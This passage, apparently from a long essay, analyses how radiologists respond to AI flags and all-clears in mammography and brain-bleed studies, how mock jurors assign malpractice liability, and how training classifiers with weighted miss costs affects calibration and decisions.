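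Readers may follow a wrong suggestion because they overlook something or because they hesitate to act on what they see. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* provides evidence of such hesitation among residents, doctors still training as specialists. When the AI's estimate was wrong but residents chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time. They had assessed the images correctly, so overlooking something can't explain these errors.

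### Germany: a warning after the reader says "normal"

PRAIM, a study within Germany's national screening programme, recorded what radiologists did when an AI disagreed with them in routine work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI came from Vara, a company that employs some of the paper's authors.

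Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, the case goes to a meeting with at least one senior colleague. The AI tagged 57% of examinations "normal" in the worklist before anyone read them. If a radiologist marked one of the most suspicious 1.5% as normal, the AI could then issue a warning that showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The AI gave no verdict on the rest.

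Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the AI software. At least one reader used it for 260,739 women, and neither reader did for the other 201,079. After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.7 in the group without AI, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates did not differ significantly, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

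The warning appeared in 2,233 examinations that a radiologist had called normal. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of these, or 48%. Those cases led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The table compares these cases with examinations that went to a meeting despite the AI's "normal" tag.

| Examinations in the AI group | Number | Recalls | Cancers | False alarms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
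| Accepted warnings | 1,077 | 541 | 204 | 1.7 |
| Discussed despite a "normal" tag | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 | 94 |
| All | 260,739 | 11,603 | 1,679 | 5.9 |

Accepting the AI's warnings was very productive. Recalling women despite its all-clear was worthwhile only if missing a cancer was more than 94 times as bad as a false alarm, even before counting the work of reading the 154,891 examinations the AI had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

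Radiologists rejected half the warnings, 1,156 in all, even though accepting one led only to a discussion, which does far less harm than a needless recall. If missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a needless discussion, a radiologist should accept any warning with more than about a 1% chance of being right. Rejecting all 1,156 was therefore the better policy only if fewer than about 12 of the women had a cancer that a discussion would have caught. Among the accepted warnings, 19% led to a cancer diagnosis. The rejected ones were presumably less convincing, but nobody yet knows how many concerned real cancers. Eisemann and colleagues plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

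For the same reason, we can't calculate relative AI reliance for these flags. We know that radiologists rightly switched in 204 cases, but not how often they wrongly kept their original reading. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because the second reader could have flagged some of them independently.

The data on all-clears are harder to interpret. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group, and 25 among 107,164 in the group without AI. At the rate without AI, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The difference could mean that the tag made them less attentive, though the numbers of cancers are small. They did read tagged examinations faster, in a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for those without a verdict, but tagged examinations probably take less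 time because they look more clearly normal. Radiologists also recalled a slightly larger share of tagged examinations in the AI group, 1.2% against 1.1%, which doesn't suggest blind trust.

### Sweden: a randomised trial

MASAI, a trial in the Swedish screening programme, randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI-supported procedure. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Readers first looked at the images without the AI's marks, then with any marks it had made. A score below 10 therefore worked like a partial all-clear, because it removed the second reader.

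*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one. They are the best available measure of misses, although some are new tumours that nobody could have seen earlier. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the interval rates, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) gives the sensitivity and specificity.

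| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and false alarms in 1.5% of women in both groups. AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. Finding more cancers without more false alarms is an improvement however we weigh a missed cancer against a false alarm, as long as the extra cancers are worth finding.

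Interval cancers fell much less than detection rose, by about one for every seven extra cancers found at screening. The fall, about 11 cases among 53,000 women, was not statistically significant, but the result did show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse. The next round of screening might have found many of the other extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm. The same concern applies to PRAIM, where more than half of the increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become invasive. Counting each extra detection as a prevented miss would therefore overstate the benefit.

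### Why the field results look better

In the laboratory, a wrong all-clear led people to miss cancers, but detection rose in both field studies. These results are compatible because the laboratory aids were wrong much more often. Patterson and Kunar's aid gave the all-clear to a third of all cancers. In PRAIM, only 45 of the 2,881 cancers that screening found (1.6%) were in examinations the AI had tagged "normal".

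Without AI, radiologists found about 0.23 cancers per 1,000 examinations that the AI tagged normal. If the tag had made them miss all of these, the loss would have been roughly 0.14 cancers per 1,000 women screened. Accepted warnings led to 0.78 diagnoses per 1,000, so radiologists could rely far too much on all-clears and still find more cancers overall. The same reasoning applies to Bernstein and colleagues' chest X-ray study. They planted errors, so they measured the harm of a wrong all-clear but not how often one would occur in practice.

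Timing may also have helped. In an earlier experiment by Kunar, people missed fewer cancers when the aid's marks appeared after they had searched the image. MASAI's marks and PRAIM's warnings came after the first look. But PRAIM's "normal" tags came before it, and they resemble the messages that did worst in Patterson and Kunar's experiments.

PRAIM fits less well with the idea that people readily follow an AI's flags. Its radiologists rejected more than half of the warnings that contradicted them, even though they had already failed to see the problem and a miss could be fatal. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also gave little weight to AI predictions. In Dratsch's experiment, by contrast, the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion before they had to commit to a rating, so they had no earlier answer to revise.

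PRAIM's group comparison also depends heavily on adjustment, because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read examinations it had tagged normal and switched to other software for the rest. Before adjustment, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 against 38.4 in the other group. It also had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 against 6.0, a smaller advantage than after adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read the examination. Several checks supported their result, but no adjustment can guarantee that the groups were otherwise alike.

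MASAI avoids this problem through randomisation, but it tested the whole procedure at once, so its totals can't separate the effect of the marks from that of the risk scores or of using one reader instead of two. Other trials use different procedures. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the AI in ScreenTrustCAD as an independent reader whose results the radiologists didn't see, so it couldn't influence their first judgement.

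According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), nearly 700,000 women are due to take part in a new programme over three years. A trial of that size could test the all-clear directly by showing the "normal" tag on a random half of qualifying examinations and hiding it on the rest. But at the rate in PRAIM's group without AI, 400,000 tagged examinations would contain only about 90 cancers that radiologists normally find, so the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, such as the tag causing radiologists to miss half of those cancers.

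## Mock juries and the doctor who overruled the AI

PRAIM's radiologists rejected 1,156 of the AI's warnings. If one of the women in these cases later learns that she had cancer, her lawyer can argue that the radiologist dismissed a correct warning. A court may then judge the radiologist more harshly than if there had been no AI.

Even without AI, radiologists face more legal risk from a miss than from a false alarm. Leonard Berlin found in 1995 that most malpractice suits against radiologists in Cook County, Illinois, alleged a missed diagnosis, and according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, there is no reason to think this has changed. Most of the British claims described in *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* also concerned a missed or delayed diagnosis of a tumour. Berlin explained that such cases are hard to defend because jurors can see an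 abnormality on an image once somebody has pointed it out, and they wonder how a trained radiologist could have missed it.

### Who the jurors blamed

Michael Bernstein, who also led the chest X-ray study with planted errors, and his colleagues tested how AI affects such judgments in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, which appeared in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. They recruited 1,334 US adults to act as jurors. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that left the patient with irreversible brain damage, and 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer that killed the patient. The jurors answered only one question, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" A "no" counted as siding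 with the patient.

The experimenters varied only what jurors learned about the AI. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
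| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Overruling a correct AI flag hurt the radiologist's defence compared with having no AI (p = 0.01 for the brain bleed). When the AI also missed the abnormality, its miss made no statistically detectable difference to the defence.

Learning the AI's error rates made jurors much more lenient about the brain bleed. In the cancer case the reductions were only 6 or 7 percentage points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein's explanation that people tend to think AI is "magic" and sympathise more with radiologists when they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the 50% figure better than the 1% figure, which makes the AI's all-clears look very reliable.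 Perhaps jurors reasoned that a bleed missed by such a good system must have been hard to see.

Jurors who saw error rates still sided with the patient more often when the radiologist had overruled an AI flag than when the AI had also missed the abnormality. The gap was 15 percentage points for the brain bleed and 17 for the cancer, compared with 23 and 15 among jurors who did not see error rates.

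### What the gap does to the action threshold

This gap is a penalty for contradicting a flag, like the extra cost of a miss in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Let s be the chance that a miss leads to a lawsuit, q the chance that the radiologist loses it, and L what losing costs the radiologist in money, time and reputation. The threshold becomes

p* = c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss + s · q · L).

All the amounts in this example are assumptions. Before any legal costs, a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 10. One miss in ten leads to a lawsuit, and losing the lawsuit costs the radiologist 100 units. The chance of losing is the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case.

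| Situation | Expected legal cost of a miss | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 9.1% |
| AI gave an all-clear | 5.0 | 6.3% |
| No AI | 5.6 | 6.0% |
| AI raised a flag | 7.3 | 5.5% |
| AI raised a flag; jurors know half its flags are wrong | 4.9 | 6.3% |

Most of the drop comes from liability for misses in general. The penalty for contradicting a flag makes the threshold only 0.8 percentage points lower than after an all-clear, but this still changes some decisions. If a patient has a 6% chance of a bleed, given all the evidence including the AI's output, the radiologist orders a further test after a flag but not after an all-clear. Testing 1,000 such patients would prevent 60 misses, worth 600 units, and cause 940 false alarms. This is defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to protect themselves rather than because the patient needs them.

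A larger L would lower both thresholds, but a miss after a flag could cost the radiologist at most 1.46 times as much as a miss after an all-clear (72.9 divided by 50.0). For the lung cancer, the limit is 1.24. These limits assume that a flag doesn't make a lawsuit more likely. If a flag doubled the chance of a lawsuit, the threshold after a flag would fall to 3.9%.

Jurors also decide together, which could widen the gap. If 12 jurors voted independently and the majority won, with ties split evenly, a doctor would have a 50% chance of losing if 50% of individual jurors sided against the doctor, and about a 95% chance if 72.9% did. Real jurors discuss the case before voting, and many courts require more than a simple majority.

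Jurors may be right to treat the two misses differently. They can't observe p, and a radiologist who dismisses a flag has probably sent home a patient at higher risk. From the radiologist's side, though, the penalty counts the flag twice, since the flag has already raised p. With the error rates in the experiment, the chance of a bleed before considering the radiologist's own reading is 50% after a flag and 1% after an all-clear. At a cost ratio of 10, radiologists should clear a patient at 50% only if their own reading cuts the odds of a bleed at least tenfold. Yet jurors became more forgiving when they heard that half the flags were wrong, even though a flag that is right half the time is worth heeding.

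### Reading the scan twice

A hospital can change how its radiologists use AI. Bernstein and colleagues tested one such change in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, which later appeared in Nature Health. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged a brain bleed on the patient's CT scan, but the radiologist saw none. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

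In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI and then again with the result. Jurors sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (74.7%) when the radiologist read the scan once and 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read it twice (p = 0.0002). The single-reading rate is close to the 72.9% in the earlier experiment, and the double-reading rate is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI. In the worked example, a double reading would raise the threshold after a flag from 5.5% to 6.1%.

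The second radiologist missed the bleed twice, so the jurors' leniency needs explaining. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. The deference explanation fits poorly, because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. Jurors may simply have thought that someone who looked twice had taken more care. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of readings from the effect of their order. A radiologist who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's result might get the same benefit from one full reading and a brief check.

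The AI flagged the bleed in both versions, so we don't know whether double reading also helps when the AI misses it. If it helps equally, the gap stays the same. Double reading also takes time, although Bernstein and colleagues expect it to make radiologists less likely to follow the AI's mistakes.

### From mock jurors to courts

Participants in these experiments read a short written case. They heard no expert witnesses, did not deliberate and did not set damages. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, and the rest can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Jurors' views still matter in settlements, because lawyers negotiate with a possible verdict in mind. But a 23-point gap in a survey is several steps removed from any cost to a radiologist.

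The scenarios also contain only misses, so jurors never judged a radiologist who followed a false flag. That error could be serious in the brain-bleed case, because a stroke patient might go without a drug that could limit the damage. If jurors punished it too, liability would make both errors worse for the radiologist, and the threshold might hardly move. A study could measure how jurors judge that error by showing the same jurors a patient harmed by a false flag.

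Professional judges might be less impressed by AI than the public. German courts usually appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions carry great weight. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 US laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated the doctor's decision from 1 (least reasonable) to 7.

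| Judges | Accepted standard dose | Rejected standard dose | Accepted nonstandard dose | Rejected nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laypeople | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

A doctor who rejects a standard dose recommended by the AI departs from both the AI and normal practice, while one who rejects a nonstandard dose departs only from the AI. If the two effects add up, averaging the difference between accepting and rejecting across the two doses isolates the penalty for contradicting the AI. That penalty is 0.42 points among US laypeople, 0.50 among German physicians and about 0.2 among German laypeople. So the physicians penalised a colleague for overruling the AI at least as much as the US laypeople did, and a naive belief that AI is perfect can't be the whole explanation.

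The US results replicated an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). They also show a limit to the penalty, since participants judged accepting and rejecting the AI's advice about equally reasonable when it recommended something unusual. The AI recommended a dose and didn't flag or clear a finding, so the ratings can't be converted into a threshold for action.

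Legal scholars had expected courts to be slower to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's advice. HealthExec reports that W. Nicholson Price and colleagues predicted in 2019 that doctors would be able to defend an unusual treatment by citing an AI's advice well before that happened. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that there are still few precedents that could settle the matter.

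### Do radiologists respond?

In a survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, over 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. The paper also notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, where a patient's lawyer could later find them.

There is much less evidence that this fear changes how radiologists use AI. In Bernstein's earlier chest X-ray study, keeping the AI's result on file made radiologists slightly more likely to agree with it, whether it was a flag or an all-clear. The mock-jury results can explain only the increased agreement with flags. Jurors gave radiologists little or no credit for agreeing with a wrong all-clear, so fear of a lawsuit should not have made radiologists more willing to accept one.

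Radiologists in routine practice don't seem to feel bound by flags either. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used an AI that looks for brain bleeds. Half trusted it when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. But a radiologist can distrust a flag and still order a test for legal protection, and the survey figures don't show how often that happened. Fear of liability might also be one reason radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's hospitals rejected fewer flags over time.

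Disagreements like those in the mock trials do occur. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, AI programs flagged 24 brain bleeds that the first radiologist had missed among 3,902 emergency scans, or about one per 160 scans. A second radiologist caught 16 of them. In another 209 scans, at least one program or radiologist flagged a bleed that wasn't there. Many of the programs' false flags were easy to dismiss, and a radiologist who is nearly certain there is no bleed would still dismiss them at a threshold of 5.5%, so any extra tests would come from the borderline cases.

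Researchers could measure defensive testing directly by comparing follow-up rates for flagged scans with the same estimated risk before and after a change in liability law.

### Who should be liable?

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and a colleague argued in JAMA Health Forum in 2025 that too much responsibility for AI errors shifts to clinicians because people assume clinicians control the technology. Doctors have to use AI to avoid mistakes but also know when to overrule it, often without being able to see how it reached its result. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) describes the researchers' proposed remedies, which include checklists, training on simulated cases and feedback on when the AI was right. In the example, better feedback would make p more accurate without changing the threshold.

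The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, wants to change the law. Its October 2026 framework divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework targets indemnification clauses, which can pass a vendor's legal costs to its customers. In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products used as intended injure patients. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose performance data, and wants hospitals and other organisations to be held responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use.

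One argument for keeping doctors liable is that they want to keep control. The AMA's policies call for physicians to lead all use of AI in health care, as Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. A second argument is that shielding doctors may leave patients with nobody to sue. In an Alabama case over a death, the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence left final decisions to doctors. The AMA's plan would therefore depend on making developers or hospitals pay as well.

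Liability may also correct for doctors who care too little about a miss. Suppose a radiologist counts the patient's 10 units of harm as only 5. With no liability, the threshold is 16.7%, which is too high. An expected legal cost of 5 units, as after an all-clear in the example, brings it back to the correct 9.1%. After a flag, the expected legal cost of 7.3 units lowers it to 7.5%, which is somewhat too cautious but closer to the correct value than 16.7%.

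The AMA's shield might also do little for the radiologists in the mock trials, because the AI they overruled was right and so did not injure their patients. The shield would more naturally protect a radiologist who accepted a wrong all-clear. If it removed liability only in that case, the threshold after an all-clear in the original example would rise from 6.3% to 9.1%, while the threshold after a flag would stay at 5.5%. The gap would grow from 0.8 to 3.6 percentage points, giving radiologists a stronger legal reason to agree with the AI whatever its output.

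## Training a classifier to treat a miss as 99 times worse

Liability gives the radiologist who makes the decision more reason to avoid a miss. A developer can also build extra weight on misses into the AI before anyone reads the scan. If the radiologist doesn't know what the developer did, that extra weight may enter the decision twice or not at all.

### Three places to apply the cost ratio

If a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm, the action threshold is 1%, so the right decision is to recall a patient with a 2% chance of disease.

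In the simplest arrangement, the radiologist applies the ratio. The AI reports a probability of 2%, and the radiologist compares it with the 1% threshold. Alternatively, the developer builds that threshold into the AI, so the radiologist sees a flag, perhaps without a number.

Applying the ratio in training changes the score itself. A classifier learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, usually minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Weighting misses 99 to 1 means multiplying this loss by 99 whenever the patient is ill. Among patients whose true probability of disease is q, a score of s then has an average loss of

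−99 · q · log(s) − (1 − q) · log(1 − s),

which is smallest when

s = 99q / (99q + 1 − q).

The weighting multiplies the odds of disease by 99, so a true probability of 1% becomes a score of 50%, and 2% becomes 67%. A cut-off of 50% on the weighted score therefore flags the same patients as a cut-off of 1% on the true probability.

In theory, each of the three arrangements leads to the same decisions when used alone. But training with weights might also change how well the classifier tells ill patients from healthy ones.

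### Worse by its own standard

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested the common assumption that a classifier serves people best if its training reflects how bad each kind of error is for them. They used 91,324 chest X-rays from a public collection, each labelled with one disease or "no finding". Only about 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia.

They trained a neural network with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1 against every other label. They then trained the same network without weights and converted its probabilities with the formula above, extended to several diseases. They repeated each procedure five times and judged both by the 99-to-1 loss on separate test images. The weighted network's average loss was 0.805, compared with 0.749 for the network adjusted afterwards, even though the weighted network was trained to reduce this loss. The worst of the five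 unweighted runs (0.755) had a lower loss than the best weighted one (0.796).

In a second application, Autor and colleagues used a different kind of network and two standard collections of everyday images, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They gave the extra weight to the hardest category in each, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. The last column of the table shows how much adjusting afterwards improved the final classifications when a correct answer in the weighted category counts 99 times as much as a correct answer in any other.

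| Category weighted 99 to 1 | Loss, weighted in training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in classifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

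The loss measures the quality of the probabilities, but a better probability changes a decision only if it moves across the threshold, so a 27% reduction in loss for cats hardly affected the classifications. The gain for pneumonia is larger but is based on few cases, only about 55 if pneumonia was as common in the test images as in training. Repeating the training five times reduces the effect of chance in training, but not in which patients ended up in the test.

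The unweighted network needs the adjustment, because without it the network did worse on the 99-to-1 loss than the weighted one. The adjustment also lets hospitals with different cost ratios share one network, with each hospital applying its own ratio to the network's probabilities.

### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by dividing the classifier's task into learning, which separates images by how likely they are to show pneumonia, and choosing, which turns each likelihood into a score. This division is a tool for analysis, and a real network need not work in two steps.

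Weighting the loss leads to the right choices, because the formula gives exactly the scores needed when a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm. But the loss also determines how much training rewards each improvement in what the classifier learns, and "incentive" here means only that reward.

Suppose that a classifier scores every patient in a group at 30% risk, when half have a 10% risk and half a 50% risk. Without weights, learning to separate them moves the scores from 30% to 10% and 50%. When a miss is weighted 99 times as heavily, the scores move from 98% to 92% and 99%. Almost everybody already has a high score in the weighted case, so the separation reduces the loss by only about a thirteenth as much, assuming the weights for pneumonia and no pneumonia add up to the same total in both cases. If all the weight were on pneumonia, always answering "pneumonia" would give zero loss,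 and learning to separate patients couldn't lower it further. Scaling up both weights wouldn't help, because engineers would have to compensate with smaller adjustments at each step.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the argument. Learning to separate patients with a 0.1% chance of disease from those with a 1% chance reduces the weighted loss about 1.4 times as much as the unweighted loss. With a threshold of 1%, decisions are hardest in this range, and when a disease is rare, many patients fall within it. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive at extreme probabilities and might help where early learning is easy. Their experiments compare final results and don't measure the incentive itself, so something else may have held the pneumonia network back.

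Noise is one possible explanation, because about 190 pneumonia images carried roughly 23% of the total weight in training, and peculiarities of those few images could have had a large influence. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because, if it were right, unweighted training would do better even without the adjustment. Noise could still be a contributing cause, but the cat result counts against it as the only one, since a tenth of the images in that collection show cats.

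It is also unclear how far the finding extends. Some of the same researchers had earlier found a statistically significant but small effect in a task with only two classes, pneumonia and no pneumonia. Many radiology products make this kind of yes-or-no decision. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) derives a case in which weighting helps when two classes are only mildly separated and hurts when they are far apart. The paper measures performance by the error rate on whichever class the classifier handles worse, rather than by a 99-to-1 loss. Developers therefore have good reason to compare the two procedures on their own data, but not to assume that weighting always does harm.

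### Counting the cost twice, or not at all

Whichever procedure the developer uses, the radiologist needs to know what the score means. Suppose that the developer trained with 99-to-1 weights and the radiologist takes the score for a probability. The radiologist also considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and so recalls anyone with a score above 1%. A weighted score of 1% corresponds to a true risk of 1 in 9,802, because

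99 · q / (1 − q) = 1/99, so q / (1 − q) = 1/9,801.

The radiologist is acting as if a miss were 9,801 times as bad as a false alarm. By comparison, applying a λ of 2 only to misses would raise the ratio from 99 to 198.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the AI has already allowed for the costs when it hasn't. The radiologist then treats an ordinary probability as a weighted score and recalls only patients above 50%, as if both errors were equally bad.

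| True risk | Score after 99-to-1 training | Correct decision | Costs counted twice | Costs not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.5% | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| 0.1% | 9% | Clear | Recall | Clear |
| 2% | 67% | Recall | Recall | Clear |
| 10% | 92% | Recall | Recall | Clear |
| 60% | 99% | Recall | Recall | Recall |

Counting the costs twice causes 999 false alarms among 1,000 patients with a 0.1% risk. This avoids one miss, which is only as bad as 99 false alarms. Among 1,000 patients with a 10% risk, leaving the costs out avoids 900 false alarms but causes 100 misses, which are as bad as 9,900 false alarms.

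An observer who saw only the decisions could easily conclude that the first radiologist was extremely averse to misses and the second indifferent to them, though both agree on the costs. A study that infers cost ratios from decisions made with AI therefore has to establish what the doctors thought the score meant.

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), the scores of models trained with class weights differed from the true frequency of disease by an average of 23 to 29 percentage points. Retraining two of the models without weights cut the gap to 0.3 points or less. Recalibration, which means matching scores to observed frequencies, also corrected the weighted models without changing how well they ranked patients.

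Reversing the formula is not always enough. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026) found that the shift in scores depends on how the model learns, and that strong limits on a model's parameters can make the shift smaller than the weights imply. Recalibration also made an unweighted model's rankings noticeably worse on 3 of 11 datasets when there were few positive examples to learn from. A hospital with only a handful of confirmed cancers would face the same problem.

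### Advice for an expert who fears misses

The higher cost of a miss can also be counted twice, first by an AI that takes it into account in its advice and then by an expert who favours advice that guards against misses. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) simulated this in *The Value of AI Advice*, using heart disease data and treating a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm.

Their simulated expert diagnoses each patient before seeing any advice. The expert recognises the disease in only 60% of the younger patients who have it but correctly diagnoses 95% of other patients. The chance that the expert accepts contradictory advice depends on how confident the expert and the AI are. To reflect that a miss is worse than a false alarm, Wolczynski and colleagues multiply that chance by 1.5 when the AI flags a disease the expert has ruled out, and by 0.5 when the AI clears a patient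 the expert has diagnosed. An expert who would otherwise accept 40% of contradictory advice accepts 60% of these flags and 20% of these all-clears.

They compared two AI advisers, both designed with the 3-to-1 costs in mind. One advised on every patient. The other, called TeamRules, took account of the expert's weaknesses and of which advice the expert would probably accept, and it withheld advice that it expected to do more harm than good. These are the changes per 1,000 patients, compared with the expert working alone:

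| Adviser | Fewer misses | Extra false alarms | Net benefit, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises on every patient | 27 | 79 | 2 |
| TeamRules | 73 | 94 | 122 |

TeamRules increased the expert's total errors by 17.6% but reduced the harm, because it led to fewer misses and more false alarms. False alarms for healthy patients rose more than fivefold, but the tradeoff is worthwhile whenever a miss is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

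No real expert took part, and the multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5 are assumptions. Their ratio is 3, the same as the cost ratio, but nobody measured whether doctors respond to a 3-to-1 cost in this way. The simulation shows what an adviser could gain if experts behaved like this, but not how unequal costs actually change which advice they accept. Some evidence from breast screening points the other way. PRAIM's radiologists rejected just over half of the AI's warnings, and the readers in Al-Bazzaz's study often dropped their own suspicions after the AI gave an all-clear, although that AI raised few flags for them to accept.

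### What a user must be told

A radiologist can avoid both counting mistakes with three pieces of information: a calibrated probability (one that matches how often patients with that score are ill), the cut-off, and the cost ratio behind it. For example, a report could read, "This patient's risk is 2%. The system flags anyone above 1%, because it treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm." A radiologist who considers a miss 20 times as bad would use a cut-off of 4.8%, and can see that this flag reflects someone else's view of the costs.

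The cut-off alone does not show how heavily a classifier weights a miss, since 50% on a weighted score and 1% on a true probability amount to the same rule. The same cut-off may also mean different things on different machines. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found that the best cut-off for one AI was 16 on Philips equipment, 30 on GE and 37 on Siemens. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a UK programme in which the vendor's preset cut-off led to the recall of 48.3% of women. Local calibration brought this down to 13.0%, but a software upgrade on the mammography equipment then roughly tripled the recall rate, even though the upgrade could not plausibly have changed the relative costs of a miss and a false alarm that much.

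There seems to be no count of how many radiology products state a cost ratio, but the evidence suggests that users often lack much simpler information. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products, many of them for radiology, which earned between 6.4% and 60.9% of the possible points. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes a "buyer beware" approach in which radiologists must interpret performance figures that vendors don't report in a standard way. Users may not be asking for the ratio either. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* lists eight questions that potential users put to vendors. They cover accuracy, training data and possible misuse, but not the cut-off or the relative cost of errors.

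*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial products at the manufacturers' default cut-offs, because probability scores and adjustable cut-offs weren't available for both. One product found more of the fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, while the other raised fewer false alarms about them. The first manufacturer may have treated a miss as worse, relative to a false alarm, than the second did, or the products may differ in how well they separate X-rays with these findings from those without. A hospital choosing between them can't tell which explanation is right from the flags.

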